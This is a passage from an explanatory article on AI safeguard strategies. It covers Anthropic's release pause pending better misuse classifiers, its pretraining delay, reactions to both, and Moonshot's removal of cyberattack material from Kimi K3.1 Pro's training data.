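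Some press coverage confused this pause with a separate delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is meant to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights, and that existing models remain available. The training delay has an earliest end date, but the end of the release pause depends on the classifiers, and the quoted passage doesn't specify the recall or false-positive rate required.

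The decision contrasts with Anthropic's position in August, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two positions are compatible, since the earlier one depended on the safeguards being in place, but together they suggest that Anthropic found its classifiers harder to improve than it had expected, or that the new models needed stronger ones.

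Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on the choices its builders make, including which safeguards they use and how they test them. He hopes that visible restraint by one company will pressure others to match it. Anthropic also backed its pause with staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models.

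Investors did not appear to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Earlier in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had already declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

The response in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was more mixed. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and supported several of Amodei's legislative proposals. But he called the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" and objected that the company's strategy involves racing to build superintelligence. Better misuse filters would not address that objection, because they control what customers can do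 with a model, not how quickly the company builds the next one.

If the goal is only to keep a classifier current, the pause is the surest way to avoid the gap in the 90-day example, because the company doesn't release the model until the classifier is ready. But pausing is expensive, and a company under more commercial pressure might choose a lower standard.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

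A developer can also make a model less dangerous by removing material from its training data. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026.

This approach needs no wrapper, so Moonshot has no classifier to renew or threshold to adjust. That is a particular advantage for models with public weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro (public since November), because anyone running their own copy can leave out a classifier.

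Leaving out the material may not remove the ability, however, and any loss affects people who defend computer systems as well as attackers. Moonshot can't restore a lost ability for approved users, as Anthropic can by relaxing a classifier. If Moonshot overlooked a danger, it would have to train the model again to cover it. Anyone with the weights could try to undo the removal by fine-tuning the model on the missing material.
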